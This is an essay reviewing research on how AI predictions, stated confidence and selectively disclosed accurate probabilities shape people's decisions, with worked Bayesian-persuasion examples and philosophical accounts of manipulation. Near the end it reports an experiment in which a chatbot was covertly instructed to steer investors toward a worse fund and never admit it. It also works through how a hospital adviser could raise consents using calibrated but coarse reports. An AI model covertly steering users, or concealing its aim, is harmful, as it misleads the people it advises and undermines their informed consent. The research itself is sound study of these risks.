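In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people change their choices when they believe an AI system has already predicted what they will choose. Their four studies, with 1,305 participants, used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A participant can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A contains $1. Before she chooses, she learns that an AI system has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that she would take only that box, and is empty if it predicted that she would take both. She does not see the prediction, and her choice cannot change what is in the box.

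| | Prediction: only Box B | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |
| She takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |

Whichever prediction the system made, she gets $1 more by taking both boxes. This is causal reasoning, which considers only what her choice can bring about. Evidential reasoning treats her choice as a clue to what the system predicted. If she takes only Box B, a good predictor probably foresaw it, so the box is probably full. Let q be the probability that the prediction is right. On evidential reasoning, she expects 3q dollars from taking only Box B, and from taking both boxes she expects

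q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q.

Taking only Box B looks better when 3q is greater than 4 − 3q, which means when q is above two-thirds.

In the first study, 41% of people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, the figures were about 43% and 15%. No AI system had predicted anything, and the researchers gave no information about the supposed system's accuracy. People seem to have assumed that AI could predict what they would do.

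Naito and Shirado conclude that the supposed prediction moved people from causal to evidential reasoning, but their own data cast doubt on this. In the second study, people who faced the AI system put its accuracy at about 62% on average, below the two-thirds needed for evidential reasoning to favor taking only Box B. At 62%, a person would expect $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both boxes. People who gave up the dollar also did not think the system was significantly more accurate than the others did. Some individuals surely had higher estimates, but many who gave up the dollar were probably not working out the odds. They may just have felt that they would be caught and punished for taking both boxes.

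Belief in free will made no difference to whether people gave up the dollar. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give it up, so ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation. Human experts' predictions also had this effect. In a third study, which used imaginary situations such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 26.7% of cases after an AI prediction, 36.6% after a human expert's prediction and 10.6% with no prediction.

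In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For one group, the system always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share who took only Box B fell over the rounds, to 30.6% in the last, which made the predictions more accurate. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But these participants found Box B empty every time, and anyone who notices that will start taking Box A too. It is more surprising that nearly a third still refused the dollar in Box A in the last round, twice the share in the second study's random condition.

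The two-box task has no moral content, because only the participant gains or loses. Its results are evidence that a supposed prediction can make people give up something they could have had, but no one has tested whether people would also give up a moral aim because an AI had predicted that they would fail.

### Norm, challenge or constraint

Suppose again that two months of exercise would cut the hip patient's risk from 4% to 2%. An app uses the records of similar patients to estimate a 70% chance that she will drop out. Unlike the 2% and the 4%, this estimate is about something she is still deciding.

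A person who is told that most people like her drop out might see dropping out as normal and nothing to be ashamed of, and might put less effort into continuing. Gorny and colleagues tested whether predictions change perceived norms in the dictator game by asking players how much others would give and which amounts were socially appropriate. The answers did not differ significantly between players who had seen predictions and players who had not, so a change in perceived norms probably does not explain why players gave less.

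She might instead take the prediction as a challenge and exercise every day to prove the app wrong. Her estimate of the surgical risk stays the same, but her choice now also affects her picture of herself as someone who decides her own future. This is weight change, and the players who disliked pressure offer some support for it. Defiance would be good for the patient's health in this case, but if the app had predicted that she would finish, the same defiance could have led her to quit.

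Or she might take it as a constraint, as some people seem to have done with the boxes. She assumes that she is going to fail, stops considering the programme and has the operation now at 4%. This is a belief change, but about herself and not about surgery. It is not always a mistake. Given a 70% chance of dropping out, her expected risk if she waits is

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 4% = 3.4%,

and she may reasonably decide that so small an improvement is not worth two more months of pain. Her mistake would be to treat the 70% as settled when she could still lower it, perhaps by asking a friend to exercise with her.

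Any of these reactions can also make an accurate forecast inaccurate. The app was trained on records of patients who never saw a forecast. Among 100 patients with a 70% estimated chance of dropping out, 70 would normally do so. If seeing the estimate leads 20 of those 70 to finish, only 50 will drop out. If it instead discourages 15 of the other 30 from finishing, 85 will drop out. Developers who check calibration only against the old records would miss either change, so they also need to follow patients who have seen their forecasts.

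## What an AI's stated confidence does to the person who reads it

Stated confidence is about the AI system's own answer, whereas the exercise app's 70% was a forecast about the patient. For example, a chatbot might tell the hip patient that it is 90% confident she can safely take a new painkiller with her other tablets. That figure can change whether she accepts the answer and how sure she feels afterwards.

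### What the 90% refers to

Stated confidence has a fairly clear meaning for a factual answer. If the chatbot is well calibrated, there is a 10% chance that the combination is not safe. She should therefore ask a pharmacist first if she would accept at most a 5% risk of harm, even though the chatbot is probably right.

Stated confidence is harder to interpret when the question is moral. Suppose a member of a transplant committee asks a chatbot whether a kidney should go to Anna, who has waited longer, or to Ben, who is sicker, and the chatbot replies that it is 90% confident in choosing Ben. The 90% could be confidence in the facts, such as that Ben will die sooner without a transplant. It could be confidence in a moral principle, such as that sickness matters more than waiting time. Or it could be confidence that most people would choose Ben. A hospital could check the facts against patient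 records and the claim about most people with a survey. It has no comparable way to check the principle, so nobody can show that 90% confidence in it is well calibrated.

Confusing these meanings can badly mislead the committee. Suppose the chatbot should be 90% sure that Ben is sicker but only 60% sure that sickness outweighs waiting time. If the case for Ben needs both claims and they are independent, the probability that the case holds is

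0.9 × 0.6 = 54%.

A committee that reads "90% confident" would think the choice was nearly settled, when the chatbot was sure only of the medical part.

A model can also give a number without indicating what the number measures. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 answers from a small language model to dilemmas that varied the identities of the people involved. Every answer included a confidence rating, such as 8 out of 10 in the versions about religious faith and 9 out of 10 in those about sport. A reader could not tell from the rating alone whether it referred to the facts, the principle or public opinion.

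### How well models know when they are right

Researchers can measure calibration on questions with known answers. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions needed careful arithmetic. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of

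(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newest models, so users can't assume that a newer model's stated confidence is more reliable.

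The Brier score depends on a model's accuracy as well as its calibration. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.16. The best scores therefore show that a model's probabilities are informative, but they don't show that the model is right exactly 90% of the time when it reports 90%.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence of 11 models with their accuracy on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. When the guess had to be within a year of the truth, average confidence was about 34%, but the true chance of success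 was under 10%.

Reasoning models, which developers market as working through problems step by step, stated confidence much closer to their actual scores on that test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. Newer models may do better still. But *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that some small open models stated average confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

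*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but their stated confidence hardly follows it. The main problem may therefore not be that models lack information about their own limits. The researchers reduced the error by reading this internal signal and adjusting the stated confidence to match. Training may contribute to the gap, since *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain.

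### Accepting confident mistakes

Readers who can't check an answer tend to judge it by its stated confidence. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone. They then saw the answer of a supposed AI system, with its confidence described as high, medium or low, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the system to be right on half the puzzles.

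On eight puzzles, which the researchers call calibrated, the system was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven miscalibrated puzzles, it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles but only 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

Participants who started with the right answer were more likely to give it up for the system's wrong one when the system expressed high confidence. The researchers measured this with an index where 1 means that participants were as likely to give up the right answer as to keep it. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. Low confidence, however, made people more likely to reject correct advice. A similar index for these rejections was about 0.5 when the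 system was highly confident and about 6 when it was not, so at low confidence most people who could have corrected a mistake ignored the right answer.

These results show how strongly people follow stated confidence, but they are weaker evidence about calibration than the labels suggest. Calibration is measured across many answers, and each participant saw both kinds of puzzle from the same system. Its high and low confidence labels were right in 8 of 15 cases, hardly better than chance. Participants trusted them anyway, perhaps because they had no reason to expect labels that were so uninformative. The puzzles also came in a fixed order and were not the same in the two groups, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

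Telling people that an AI system's confidence is unreliable does not seem to help them use the system better. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), such warnings helped participants notice the miscalibration, but the participants then relied too little on the system and made no better decisions.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People can think an AI system is confident even when it states no confidence. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which people saw the choices of a person and a machine that behaved identically, for example in spotting a faint pattern. Participants thought the machine was more confident. The difference was smaller when the task was judging emotions, which is more subjective, and it arose partly from people's prior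 beliefs about how capable the machine was.

Having an AI's answer available may also stop people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

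The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money at stake, without AI | No money at stake, with AI | Money at stake, without AI | Money at stake, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
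| AI advice on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| AI advice on request, with reminders of the payment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Only the first of these three experiments measured how confident people were in their own answers. With money at stake, access to AI nearly doubled average confidence, from 37.7 to 73.5 out of 100. Without money at stake, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9. But accuracy fell. Across the experiments without payments, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI.

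Accuracy fell because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. They did this to rule out the possibility that people had stopped saying "I don't know" because their adviser was reliable. Newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, so the experiments do not show that AI usually makes people less accurate.

But participants didn't know that the adviser was unreliable. If q is the probability that an answer is right, the expected payment for giving it is

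10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 cents,

which is positive whenever q is above 50%. People with access to AI put their confidence at about 74% on average, so by their own estimates they were right to answer. Their mistake was to trust the AI on obscure visual details, and someone who had mostly seen AI systems answer correctly might reasonably have made it.

When money was at stake, though, people asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers, even with the same advice. Some of them evidently had doubts or memories that they ignored when a mistake cost nothing. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right, or when the question is moral.

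### When deferring is reasonable

People often do well to defer to an AI system that is more accurate than they are. In a pilot for the logic-puzzle experiment, people solved about 26% of the puzzles alone. Someone who copied every answer from the supposed AI system, ignoring its confidence, would have got 50% right. This is why Fregosi and colleagues treat rejecting correct advice as a bias, just as they treat accepting wrong advice as one.

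When an AI's stated confidence is calibrated, a reader can use it to do better than she would by copying every answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 medical questions, 70 with 95% confidence and 30 with 50% confidence. A nurse who copies every answer can expect to get 66.5 + 15 = 81.5 right. If she knows that she is right 70% of the time on the 30 doubtful questions, she can answer those herself and expect to get 66.5 + 21 = 87.5 right.

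In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a class. People who saw a model's prediction with its uncertainty made more accurate decisions than people who saw only the prediction, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. However, the researchers used the true outcomes to make sure the uncertainty estimates were good, which nobody can do when advising a patient about her future.

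In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to every wrong AI answer and no correct ones. People's acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on their acceptance of correct answers. When the AI chose where to hedge, it hedged 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones, and the hedges made no significant difference to what people accepted.

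The nurse's method also requires her to judge her own accuracy independently, and an AI system's stated confidence can interfere with that. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict strangers' incomes, first alone, then with an AI system that stated its confidence, then alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. Telling people immediately whether each decision was correct weakened the effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were slightly surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Without explanations from the AI, their confidence averaged 5.88 out of 7 when its certainty was high and 5.68 otherwise.

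A nurse who has worked for months with a chatbot that expresses high confidence may feel 90% sure of answers that she gets right 70% of the time. Feedback would help her notice the gap, but she may never learn whether many of her decisions were correct.

### Confidence in a moral answer

The case for deferring to a model's confidence depends on its record of right and wrong answers. A transplant committee may have such a record for a model's medical predictions, and can then reasonably defer to its 90% confidence that Ben is sicker. But the record cannot support weight change, which happens if reading "90% confident" leads members to treat sickness as more important than they did before.

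Researchers have hardly tested whether stated confidence has this effect. The previous section's experiments varied moral advice and the reasons for it, but not how confident the adviser claimed to be. The only experiment that appears to have done so is *Adults more readily trust confident AI and humans*, a student project at the University of Montana presented as a poster in April 2026. According to its abstract, nobody had published research on the subject. The 128 participants watched videos in which a confident informant and an uncertain one gave different answers about a pair of animals. Some questions were factual and used invented words so that nobody could know the answer. Others were moral, such as which animal should get to take the medicine.

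People found the confident informant more credible on both kinds of question, whether it was a human or an AI, but the effect was weaker for moral questions. This is slight evidence about how people respond to real advice, because the participants were mostly young women taking part for course credit and had no personal stake in the animals. The study also measured which informant they believed, not whether they came to weigh moral considerations differently.

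Models can seem certain about moral choices without giving a percentage. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on choices between two kidney patients that earlier researchers had given to people. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 choices, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%, so a model asked the same question again nearly always picked the same patient.

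People can split 83 to 17 on a question even when each of them is certain, so Dickerson and colleagues added an option to flip a coin. People used it in a wide range of cases, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still far less than people. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

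Someone may choose the coin flip out of a firm belief that a lottery is the fairest way to decide between two people with equal claims, rather than out of indecision. People may also not want to be responsible for the outcome, as Hosseini suggests in the Penn State news article *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026). A committee that consulted one of these models would seldom learn that many people, for whatever reason, would refuse to pick a patient.

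The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin instead of deciding. The models began to choose the coin flip too, but mostly in different cases from the people. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came where people had made a definite choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where people had flipped. The models in the main comparison, which ranged from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the most capable, and newer ones may behave differently.

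Training can also make a model sound more confident without improving its moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral arguments that it scored itself. The share of its advice that was indirect or hedged fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. It still took the side of whoever was telling the story about as often as before, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

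A model may abandon a moral answer even when its internal confidence is high. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether models gave way to nudges, such as appeals to an authority or to the majority. When their initial confidence was above 90%, they gave way on 41.2% of moral questions and 19.3% of factual ones. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference between moral and factual questions was not statistically significant in a model-by-model comparison. If the difference is real, a user who pushes back on a confident moral answer can often get the opposite one.

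If the 90% instead describes what most people think, there is better evidence that it would influence a reader, though that evidence comes from studying the effect of human opinions. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users decide who is at fault. Some participants then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, but none of the users' reasons. They changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a group that saw no such information. Others saw only how certain the users on each side were, and they changed their verdict or became less confident in 10.6% of cases. Both kinds of information also made some people more confident in their original verdict.

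People may have good reason to reconsider when most others disagree, because the others may have noticed something they missed. The percentages in this experiment came from 54,827 real judgments, but a chatbot that tells the committee "90% of people would choose Ben" may have no survey to support the figure. The committee's members could be just as ready to change their minds.

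## How accurate probabilities can still steer a choice

An adviser can steer people using only correct numbers, by choosing which truthful information they receive. Economists call this information design. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that it can work even on someone who reasons perfectly and knows that the adviser wants to influence her.

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a prosecutor who chooses what kind of investigation to run in order to get as many convictions as possible from a fair-minded judge. The same arithmetic applies to a hospital that wants as many patients as possible to consent to a procedure.

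### Sixty consents from thirty suitable patients

The procedure suits 30 of every 100 patients who ask about it, and the other 70 would be better off without it. Every patient knows this but can't tell which group she is in. She consents if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it suits her. The hospital's AI adviser can tell the two groups apart perfectly.

If the adviser reports nothing, all 100 patients refuse, because their 30% chance of being suitable is below the 50% they require. If it tells each patient whether she is suitable, the 30 suitable patients consent. But the hospital can get twice as many consents by programming the adviser to report "favourable" for every suitable patient and a random 3/7 of the unsuitable ones, and "unfavourable" for the rest.

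| Report | Patients it suits | Patients it does not suit | Chance that it suits a patient with this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 40 | 0% |

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(suits, given "favourable") = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

The top of the fraction is the chance that a patient is suitable and gets a favourable report, and the bottom is the chance that a patient gets a favourable report, whether suitable or not. A patient who sees "favourable" therefore consents, and 60 of the 100 patients have a procedure that suits only 30.

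The adviser could print "50%" and "0%" instead of the words, and both numbers would be perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong. The fault is in discrimination, because the adviser gives all 60 patients the same number when it could have separated the 30 who would benefit from the 30 who would not.

On average, the patients gain nothing from these reports. Without a report, all 100 refuse, which is the right decision for 70 of them. With the hospital's reports, the 30 suitable patients consent and 40 of the 70 unsuitable ones refuse, so 70 patients again decide correctly. The full truth would have led all 100 to the right decision.

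The patients' values stay the same throughout, so only their beliefs change. But 30 of the unsuitable patients raise their estimate of being suitable from 30% to 50%, when the adviser could have told them it was 0%. The new estimate is accurate for the group that received the same report, but for these 30 patients it is further from the truth than their original estimate.

### How far the hospital can go

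Bayes' rule limits the hospital in only one way. Across all the patients, their beliefs after the reports must average out to the belief they started with. Here that means

60% × 50% + 40% × 0% = 30%.

If a share q of the patients consents, and each of them needs a probability of at least t, then q × t cannot be more than 0.3. The largest possible share is therefore

q = 0.3 / t.

When t is 50%, this gives 60%. If patients consented only at 90%, the hospital could get at most 33% of them to consent, slightly more than the 30% it would get by telling the truth.

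The hospital gains because a patient who refuses at 30% also refuses at 0%. The adviser can therefore lower some patients' beliefs to zero without losing any consents, and raise the others' just to the cutoff. If there were no cutoff and each patient's chance of consenting equalled the probability on her screen, the hospital would get 30 consents however it arranged the reports.

An adviser can also steer people by saying nothing. If the procedure suited 60 of every 100 patients, then without a report all 100 would consent. The hospital would then do best if its adviser stayed silent, although 40 patients would be consenting to a procedure that didn't suit them.

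### Who knows the rule, and who has to follow it

The example assumes that the hospital and its patients start with the same 30% estimate, and that a patient at exactly 50% consents. The second assumption hardly matters, because if the adviser reported "favourable" for 29 unsuitable patients instead of 30, the chance would be 30/59, or about 51%, and 59 patients would consent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the adviser has to follow its rule and can't distort or conceal a result. If it could change its report afterwards, it would call every patient "favourable", and patients who realised this would ignore the word and refuse. Software fits the assumption better than a surgeon does, since the same program can run for every patient.

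Even an adviser that is free to conceal results can sometimes do equally well. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), it can, under some conditions, repeat a test and disclose only the best result. Suppose that a test always comes back favourable for suitable patients, and wrongly does so for 24.4% of unsuitable ones. If the adviser runs it twice, the chance that an unsuitable patient gets at least one favourable result is

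1 − (1 − 0.244)² ≈ 3/7,

exactly what the hospital wants. A patient who knows about both runs takes a favourable result to mean 50%. One who thinks that there was a single run takes it to mean about 64%. A hospital with several risk models could do something similar by showing each patient whichever estimate is lowest. Each model might be well calibrated, but the displayed numbers would be too low on average, so an audit of what patients actually saw could catch this trick.

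The remaining assumption, that the patient knows the reporting rule, is the least realistic. It makes the result more striking, because a patient's ignorance of the rule would usually help the hospital. A patient who takes "favourable" to mean "this suits you" would consent even if the adviser gave that report to all 100 patients.

With percentages, she doesn't need to know the rule. If she trusts the adviser's calibration and sees "50%", she ends up with the same belief as a patient who has worked through Bayes' rule. But she will probably also assume, falsely, that 50% is the best estimate the hospital could give her.

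### Choices that a truthful adviser has to make

A hospital is unlikely to pick unsuitable patients at random and call them favourable, but it can get much the same result by moving the boundary of a category. Suppose a model gives half of a hospital's hip patients a 1% risk of serious harm and the other half 8%, and every patient would accept a risk below 5% but refuse a higher one. Half of them consent if each sees her own figure, but all of them consent if the hospital puts everyone in one category labelled "average risk 4.5%". The 4.5% is calibrated, but half of the patients have accepted an operation they would have refused if they had been shown their own 8% risk.

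An adviser also has to choose what to compare an option with. Suppose an operation relieves pain in 80% of patients, physiotherapy in 70%, and no treatment in 20%. A clinic can truthfully advertise the operation as a gain of 60 percentage points over no treatment or 10 points over physiotherapy. A patient who sees only the larger gain may not realise that physiotherapy relieves pain nearly as often.

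Which outcomes get a number can also affect the choice, since patients may give less weight to those without one. Timing can matter too. A woman who sees a 2% risk before she meets the surgeon can use it to decide whether she wants surgery. If she sees it after she has booked the operation and arranged for someone to look after her husband, she may use it only for reassurance.

Some of these choices change how much weight people give to outcomes, as framing the same risk as survival or death can. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model leaves this out because it treats preferences as fixed, so the 60% is the maximum for steering through beliefs alone. A display that also made the benefit feel more important would lower the patient's cutoff and, by the formula above, lead to more consents.

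A designer who can't avoid influencing people still chooses whether to aim that influence at informing them or at getting their consent. A hospital might object that every display has to put something first, so it may as well choose the order that gets patients to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) answers this kind of defence with an analogy. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The analogy seems right, though limited.

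### Is it manipulation?

Many medical ethicists think manipulation makes consent invalid, but they disagree about what manipulation is. Most philosophers place it between rational persuasion and coercion. The hospital's reports are a hard case because they are all accurate.

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The hospital's scheme doesn't fit this account, because it works only if the patient draws the correct conclusion from her report. But the account is so narrow that it also excludes guilt trips and nagging. The philosopher Massimo Renzo has proposed a subtler version, in which a manipulator uses a person's own reasoning to make her respond badly to the reasons she has. Whether the hospital's scheme fits this version depends on whether a patient's reasons come from her evidence or from the facts. The 30 unsuitable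 patients who consent respond correctly to their evidence, but the facts give them good reason to refuse.

In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving her or playing on a supposed weakness. The patient in the example has no such weakness, because she knows the rule and can do the arithmetic, but real patients often can't do the arithmetic. A hospital that expected them to take "favourable" as a verdict on their own case would be exploiting them.

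*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits a person's decision-making vulnerabilities. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. So the hospital does not manipulate its patients if it publishes its rule and they understand it. It plausibly does if it shows them only "50%", because they can't easily find out that the adviser could have told them more.

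Susser and colleagues do not consider purely informational nudges, such as nutrition labels, manipulative, because they help people reflect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious and notes that the selection of accurate information might itself be manipulative. The hospital's "50%" supports this caution because it is purely informational, yet the hospital designed it to keep some patients from learning that they should refuse.

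Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one example, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter how sick with worry her parents will be if she goes there. She feels guilty and cancels her trip. His tactic can be obvious to her and still be manipulative. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman's trick would stop being manipulation as soon as the customer saw through it. Whether he manipulated her would then depend on how alert she was, and it would be tempting to deal with manipulation by teaching the public to be more watchful instead of restraining manipulators.

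In Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get a person to do something without caring whether his method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing it. The hospital chose 3/7 because it produces the most consents, and would have chosen another fraction if that had produced more. It therefore acts manipulatively even if it publishes its rule and every patient reasons perfectly. Susser and colleagues would disagree, because the hospital would be hiding nothing from its patients.

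Oddly, Klenk's account can count even a full and clear explanation as manipulative. A surgeon might explain every risk only because he has noticed that full explanations sell more operations. If he would happily switch to a misleading leaflet that sold more, he is acting manipulatively, even though his patients are well informed. Klenk can accept this because the definition concerns the influencer's conduct rather than its effect on the person influenced, and it leaves open whether that conduct is wrong. For consent, however, it matters a great deal whether the patient learned what she needed to know.

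Robert Noggle's account focuses on the patient. He argued in 2025 that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a false belief, an inappropriate emotion, too much attention to something unimportant, or giving in to pressure against one's better judgment. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects a 1996 version of this view but describes it as the most influential account.

If a patient knows the rule and believes 50%, she has made no mistake about her evidence, so on Noggle's account the hospital's scheme is at most a borderline case. But if she thinks 50% is the hospital's best estimate, the hospital has caused her to make a mistake. The account also covers weight change, because a large red figure could draw too much attention to a rare harm even if the patient knows exactly how rare it is. Whether giving the harm that much attention is a mistake may depend on the patient's own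 values.

### Steering that nobody intended

Suppose no one at the hospital thought of 3/7, but its software tries thousands of displays and keeps whichever gets the most consents. The software could easily end up grouping suitable and unsuitable patients together in much the same way, without anyone planning it.

Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention, so the software's display would be manipulation only if someone meant to influence patients covertly. Klenk's account fits the case more easily, because whoever told the software to maximise consents, without checking whether the display that got the most consents gave patients reasons or merely pushed them, was careless in Klenk's sense. Klenk leaves open whether the software is itself a manipulator or only a tool. Some other philosophers say that manipulation needs no intention, and others say that machines manipulate only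 in a looser sense of the word.

The patient's position is the same whichever of them is right. She sees a screen that exists because it made earlier patients agree. Some philosophers think that, in practice, defining manipulation matters less than identifying what is troubling about a particular influence. That seems sensible here, since a court or ethics committee could find out what the hospital set its software to maximise without first deciding whether software has intentions.

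Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy, their capacity to make their own choices. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology has this effect. Researchers have at least begun to measure how far a chatbot with a hidden aim can move people's choices.

### A chatbot that promoted the worse fund

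In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave investors in an online experiment a choice with a definite right answer. Each investor first decided how much of a fixed income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. She then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index. Provider A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

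The better provider depends only on how much she invests. At 50 units per period, the amounts that count after both fees are

A: (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7

B: (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7,

so A is better. At 100 units, they are 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B. The index multiplies both amounts by the same growth, so the worse provider pays less whatever the market does. Investors knew that the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% in each period and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, but these odds were irrelevant to the choice of provider.

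Some investors had no advice. Others chatted with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had told to steer them subtly towards one of the two providers, chosen at random, and never to admit it. A third group used the same chatbot but learned that it came from their bank, and that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice. The rest chatted with a person who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular provider.

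Without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. The table gives that share for investors who had advice.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, with its interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Member of the public on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

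The chatbot could therefore help or harm people, depending on its instructions. When it promoted the worse provider, correct choices fell from about 64% to 34%. The experiment had 3,700 participants, including the human advisers and the people who played the bank, but this fall comes from comparing two groups of about 300 investors each. The two groups took part on different days and differed somewhat in age and region of origin, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the result.

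Knowing more about money did little to protect people. Among investors who had put in enough for B to be the better provider, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot with no stated interest promoted A. People whom a chatbot had misled were also nearly as satisfied with its advice as those a chatbot had helped, with average ratings of 3.75 and 4.08 out of 5.

Disclosing the bank's interest made almost no difference, although the researchers had expected it to make investors more sceptical. The gap between 34.4% and 35.2% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The bank's name may also have made the chatbot seem more trustworthy, which could have cancelled out any suspicion.

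The disclosure was also incomplete. Investors learned that the bank stood to gain from their choice but not which provider would earn it the bonus, so they could not tell which way the advice might be biased. Susser and colleagues argue that when people learn that someone is trying to influence them, they factor this into their decision. Yet these investors, who knew that the adviser might be biased, followed its advice about as often as those who had not been warned. Repeating the experiment with a message that named the bank's preferred provider would be useful.

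The experiment did not directly test steering with accurate probabilities, because the chatbot's instructions didn't require its arguments to be true and it gave outright recommendations. Still, the fees made it easy to give true but one-sided arguments. For example, a chatbot promoting B could correctly say that B's management fee was only a third of A's, and leave out that B took three times as much as A from every payment.

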